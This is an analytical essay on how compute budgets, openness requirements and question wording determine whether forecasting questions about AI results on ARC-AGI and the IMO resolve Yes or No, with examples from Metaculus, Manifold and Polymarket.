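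People can often agree on a rule once they know what a test is for, even though no test can settle what "capability" should mean. They don't have to decide whether an expensive system is truly intelligent. ARC Prize wants a cheap, public program that solves its puzzles, so it makes sense to award prizes only to programs like that. A researcher comparing two methods should give them equal compute. A safety tester should look for the most a model can do and record what it costs.

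Problems arise when people use a result from one kind of test to answer a question that a different kind is meant to answer. High-compute o3-preview scored above 85% and cost more than $10,000. People can agree on both facts whether they think efficiency is essential to intelligence or irrelevant to it.

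## Compute limits in forecasting questions

In a forecasting question, people estimate the chance or date of an event, and the question resolves when somebody applies its written conditions and declares the answer. Forecasters enter their estimates directly on Metaculus and bet play money on Manifold, where a price of 49% means that traders put the probability at about 49%. If a question resolves on the award of a prize, the prize's limits on compute, tasks and openness apply even when they aren't in the question's text. A question that resolves on a score has only the limits its writer adds, unless the published scores already exclude expensive runs.

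### Questions about 85% on ARC

Two Metaculus questions that opened ten weeks apart in 2024 had almost the same title. *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) resolved on December 20, 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. Its four forecasters had expected July 2026. *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) was still open in November 2025, with an estimate of June 2026. Either this question had stricter conditions or its administrators judged the o3 result differently, but the titles don't show which.

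Greenblatt's question on Manifold allowed closed models but applied ARC's $10,000 limit, at least roughly. The part about reaching 85% on the public set by January 1, 2025 resolved No. A commenter reasoned that o3 had passed 85% but had cost far too much. o3's low-compute run was within the limit at ARC's first price, but it scored 82.8% on the public set.

A run between the two settings would probably not have changed the answer. Going from 6 samples to 1,024, or 7.4 doublings, added 8.7 points, about 1.2 per doubling. $10,000 would have paid for nine samples per task. If each doubling added the same number of points, nine samples would have scored roughly 83.5%, and reaching 85% would have taken about 22 samples and cost about $24,000.

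Forecasters do not always notice the limits a question inherits from a prize's rules. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved on the score of the entry that won the contest's top-score award. One trader bet No on a more lenient reading, then pointed out that the winner would have to be open source and use only $50 of compute. The traders agreed that a company scoring 50% under other conditions would not count.

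The question resolved No on December 5, 2025, when ARC Prize (2025) announced that the winning entry had scored 24%. Poetiq's software, which used a closed model, had already scored 54% on the semi-private tasks. A question about any system reaching 50% would have resolved Yes by that day.

### One result under five wordings

OpenAI's o3-preview, run with high compute, scored 87.5% on ARC's semi-private tasks in December 2024. The table shows how that result, taken alone, would have resolved five questions about ARC-AGI-1.

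| Wording | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any system scores 85% | Yes | It scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks |
| A system scores 85% on the private set | No | Nobody ran it on that set |
| A system scores 85% for under $10,000 | No | The run cost about $342,000 at ARC's first estimate |
| An open model scores 85% | No | OpenAI did not release the model |
| ARC awards the ARC Prize 2024 Grand Prize | No | The result was not an eligible contest entry |

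The four No answers give a forecaster different information. The private set answer was No because the model was not tested on that set, and it might well have passed. The cost answer was likely to change as prices fell, and another model met that condition within a year. The openness answer would have stayed No even if OpenAI had cut the cost to a dollar.

The answer under the cost wording also depends on whether the $10,000 limit applies to the whole run or to each task. Ord and others have confused the two. If the limit applies to the whole run, the answer is No at all three prices ARC has used. With a per-task limit, the correct answer for the same run was Yes at the December 2024 price ($3,420 per task), No at the March 2025 price ($34,200) and Yes again at the December 2025 price ($4,560).

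### The same wordings for ARC-AGI-2

Traders on the Manifold question *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* recorded two results from February 2026 that help to date the first score of 85%. By February 16, an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, which on 120 tasks is about half a task short of 85%. About a week later, traders were discussing a system built by the startup Confluence Labs using Gemini, which had scored 97.9% on the public tasks and was waiting for a formal test on hidden ones.

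| Wording | When it could resolve Yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any system, any task set | By about February 24, 2026 | Confluence Labs, 97.9% on public tasks |
| 85% on the private set | December 4, 2026 | Four contest teams |
| 85% for under $10,000 | December 4, 2026 at the latest | The same teams, on Kaggle's hardware |
| 85% by an open model | December 4, 2026 at the latest | The same teams, working offline |
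| An ARC Grand Prize awarded | December 2026, depending on the wording | Chen's award |

The resolution dates are about nine months apart. They could be closer if the question requires ARC to verify the score, because Confluence Labs' public result would then not be enough. The dates for ARC-AGI-1 are much further apart. A question that accepts any system scoring 85% resolves in December 2024, and one that requires a cost below $10,000 resolves by December 2025. A question that requires winning the original Grand Prize never resolves, because ARC moved the contest to new tasks.

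The last row of the table is open to interpretation. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* requires a winning submission that scores at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or its official successor. If the organisers change the threshold, resolution depends instead on a payment, or a binding promise to pay, for "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize". The question's writer probably did not expect the 2026 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-2 to go to the best written account of a solution.

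Chen scored 91.25% and reportedly won that Grand Prize, so Yes seems the right answer. The question would have been much harder to decide if the best account had come from a team that scored 60%. Nobody won the Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3, arguably the official successor, which also complicates the answer.

The required score turned out to be well within reach, though the traders had reason to doubt it. The price was 45% in June 2026, and an automated trader had put the chance at about 12% because the best contest score was 24% and only eight months remained. That automated trader had used the previous year's winning entry to predict how fast the next year's would improve.

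### The IMO Grand Challenge

The IMO Grand Challenge of 2019, by contrast, proposed giving an AI 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, as students get, but "no other limits on the computational resources it may use". The AI had to be open source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the olympiad, and it could not use the internet.

The AI would receive the problems in Lean and return formal proofs. Each proof had to be one that Lean could check within 10 minutes, and partial solutions earned nothing. The page called these rules a preliminary proposal.

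A time limit alone restricts compute very little. An entrant with 1,000 GPUs could use 9,000 GPU-hours over the two sessions, while an AIMO 3 entry had five GPU-hours. The challenge was stricter than AIMO about the timing of publication, since AIMO lets a winner wait until the award to share its model.

No one ran the challenge. Rute (2024), in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, recalled that Daniel Selsam, who had led it, wrote the rules and formed a committee, but that it went no further. In the same discussion, Buzzard called it inactive and said Selsam had come to believe that proofs in ordinary language were the better approach. Forecasters kept using its rules anyway.

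When Google DeepMind announced its gold-medal score in July 2025, Thaman (2025) pointed out in *gdm claims gold medal* that the model was proprietary and had not used Lean. Another participant suggested relaxing both conditions, since the IMO had confirmed the score and outside mathematicians would soon get to try the model. Thaman objected to waiving agreed criteria afterwards. Buzzard rejected the suggestion that the challenge was only meant to produce results people could verify, saying it was absolutely meant to require theorem provers and open-source methods.

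### How the IMO questions resolved

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* kept the challenge's time limit and unlimited compute for the 2025 olympiad but dropped the requirements for open source and Lean. OpenAI said its model worked within the students' time limits and without the internet, so its result fits those conditions. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* covers several subjects and has no openness rule. Its mathematics part resolved Yes.

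Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on July 29. It required only that some people outside the company be able to run the model and produce the solutions, but OpenAI's experimental model and Google's advanced version of Gemini did not qualify.

The wording on Polymarket, where people bet real money, was less clear. Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades, shows a market with $1 million in volume on whether "any AI" would get an IMO gold medal by the end of 2025. The market's rules then name the IMO Grand Challenge and AIMO as the sources and say it will resolve Yes if either shows that an AI has won. Neither had a winner, and the last recorded trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, months after two companies had reached gold-medal scores.

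Polymarket used the same wording for 2026, and Struct recorded Yes at 82 cents that June. In July, NVIDIA took part officially and reached a gold-medal score. This satisfies the words "any AI", but AIMO has not announced a Grand Prize winner. The 82-cent price is hard to interpret because some traders may have expected an award and others a lenient reading of the wording.

People also used a forecast about open models to make claims about all models. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes a list of median predicted dates for an AI gold medal. The median was 2043 in July 2021 and 2026 by July 2024, and the list gives July 2025 as the final result. The figures may well come from Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which opened a few months before the first forecast on the list. If so, the final entry is wrong, because that question was still open in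 August 2025, with an estimate of August 2026.

A bet between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky was closer to a test of capability. In February 2022, they forecast whether an AI built before the olympiad would win gold under the challenge's time limits by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. The gold medals settled the main prediction in Yudkowsky's favour, but neither company's model solved problem 6, the hardest that year.

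### What a question has to fix

A forecasting question should specify the task set and whether someone independent must verify the score. In February 2026, AI had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, but the best result traders cited from ARC's own testing fell just short of that threshold.

A compute budget in a forecasting question needs a unit, such as dollars per run or tokens per task. If the unit is dollars, the question also needs a date for the prices used, and the simplest choice is the day of the test. If a model has no retail price, the question writer can name a substitute price in advance or wait a fixed time for the company to set one.

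A question that resolves on a leaderboard can also take on the leaderboard's cost limit without its writer intending that. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* resolves on ARC's verified leaderboard. Nothing in the question suggests that cost matters, but a strict reading of the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's notes would exclude GPT-6 Astra, which passed 50% in September 2026 but only in runs that cost more than the limit.

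"Open" could mean that outsiders can use a model, download it or see its training data, so the question writer has to choose one meaning and give the date by which a model must meet it. The reason for a disqualification may matter too. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) counted a model that the organisers disqualified only because its makers refused the licence terms, while Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) excluded all disqualified models.

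In the 2024 contest, the first rule would have counted MindsAI's unpublished top-scoring entry, and the second would have left it out.

Forecasting questions also need rules on the software around a model and the number of attempts. In the 90% question, the creator allowed general software such as Claude Code but not software built for ARC, such as Confluence Labs'. A trader complained that this changed the question, and the creator offered to compensate him for a loss. In the IMO 2025 question, one trader wanted each AI to submit a single proof per problem, as students do. Another replied that a system writing computer-checked proofs could make a billion attempts, because efficiency did not matter.

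The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point with an imagined olympiad team. Its leader could let all six students work on a problem together, submit only their best solution, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if they failed. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could then reliably win gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replies that such details matter mainly for comparing models, since most students would still score zero even with nearly all of this help. That is fair as a judgment of how important the achievement is, but a forecaster still needs to know whether the result will count.

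Organisers may also change their rules while a question is open. To guard against this, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stated that the bar would remain 85% whatever the organisers did. The organisers kept the 85% bar but replaced the tasks. A later list of questions includes what seems to be the same one, with "(v1, 2024 dataset)" in the title and a probability of 12%, down from 49% in December 2024. Even 12% was too high, because the contest on the original tasks no longer existed.

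After ARC made its scoring more generous in April 2026, the creator of the ARC-AGI-3 question would have preferred to apply the old rules. He reluctantly accepted the new ones because ARC did not publish the data needed to calculate old scores. The change added only about half a point, so it was unlikely to affect the answer, but a larger change could have decided it.

A question opened in early 2026 could have settled most of these points as follows:

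Before January 1, 2027, will ARC Prize report a score of at least 85% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks from a run costing no more than $10,000 in total, at retail prices on the day of the test? Entries may use closed models and any software around them, and may give two answers per test grid. If ARC Prize changes the tasks or scoring and no longer reports comparable scores, the question is void.

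### When to ask two questions

Separate questions with and without a compute cap are most useful when one result could satisfy only one of them, which can be hard to foresee. On December 18, 2024, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) listed a best score of 53.6% on the leaderboard that allowed closed models and $10,000 of compute. The best contest entry scored 55.5% with about $10 of machine time. These scores might have made a second question seem unnecessary, but two days later OpenAI announced a score of 87.5%.

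A trader on the IMO 2025 question noticed that Manifold gave AI a 70% chance of winning gold while real-money markets gave it about 30%. Another suggested that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. If that was the only difference, any open-source AI that won gold would count in both. The 40-point gap was then the chance that only closed models would win gold, which is what happened. The chance that an open-source AI would win gold, given that some AI did, was 30 ÷ 70, or 43%. Someone who saw only the 30% could easily have concluded that AI was unlikely to win gold at all.

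At one point, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) listed an estimate of January 2026 for a publicly available language model winning gold and June 2026 for an open-source AI doing so. Forecasters expected openness to add about five months. They thought AIMO's own Grand Prize could take considerably longer, with a 36% chance that it would be awarded in 2028 or later.

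A second question with a limit adds little if the limit excludes nothing, as with the $2.50-per-task condition in the 2025 ARC contest. Each extra question also divides forecasters' attention. Good Judgment Open's question about the winning score attracted 17 people, who gave a 54% probability to the correct range of 20% to 30%. If a question writer expects so few forecasters, one clearly worded question about the most important result is probably better than five that differ by a clause.
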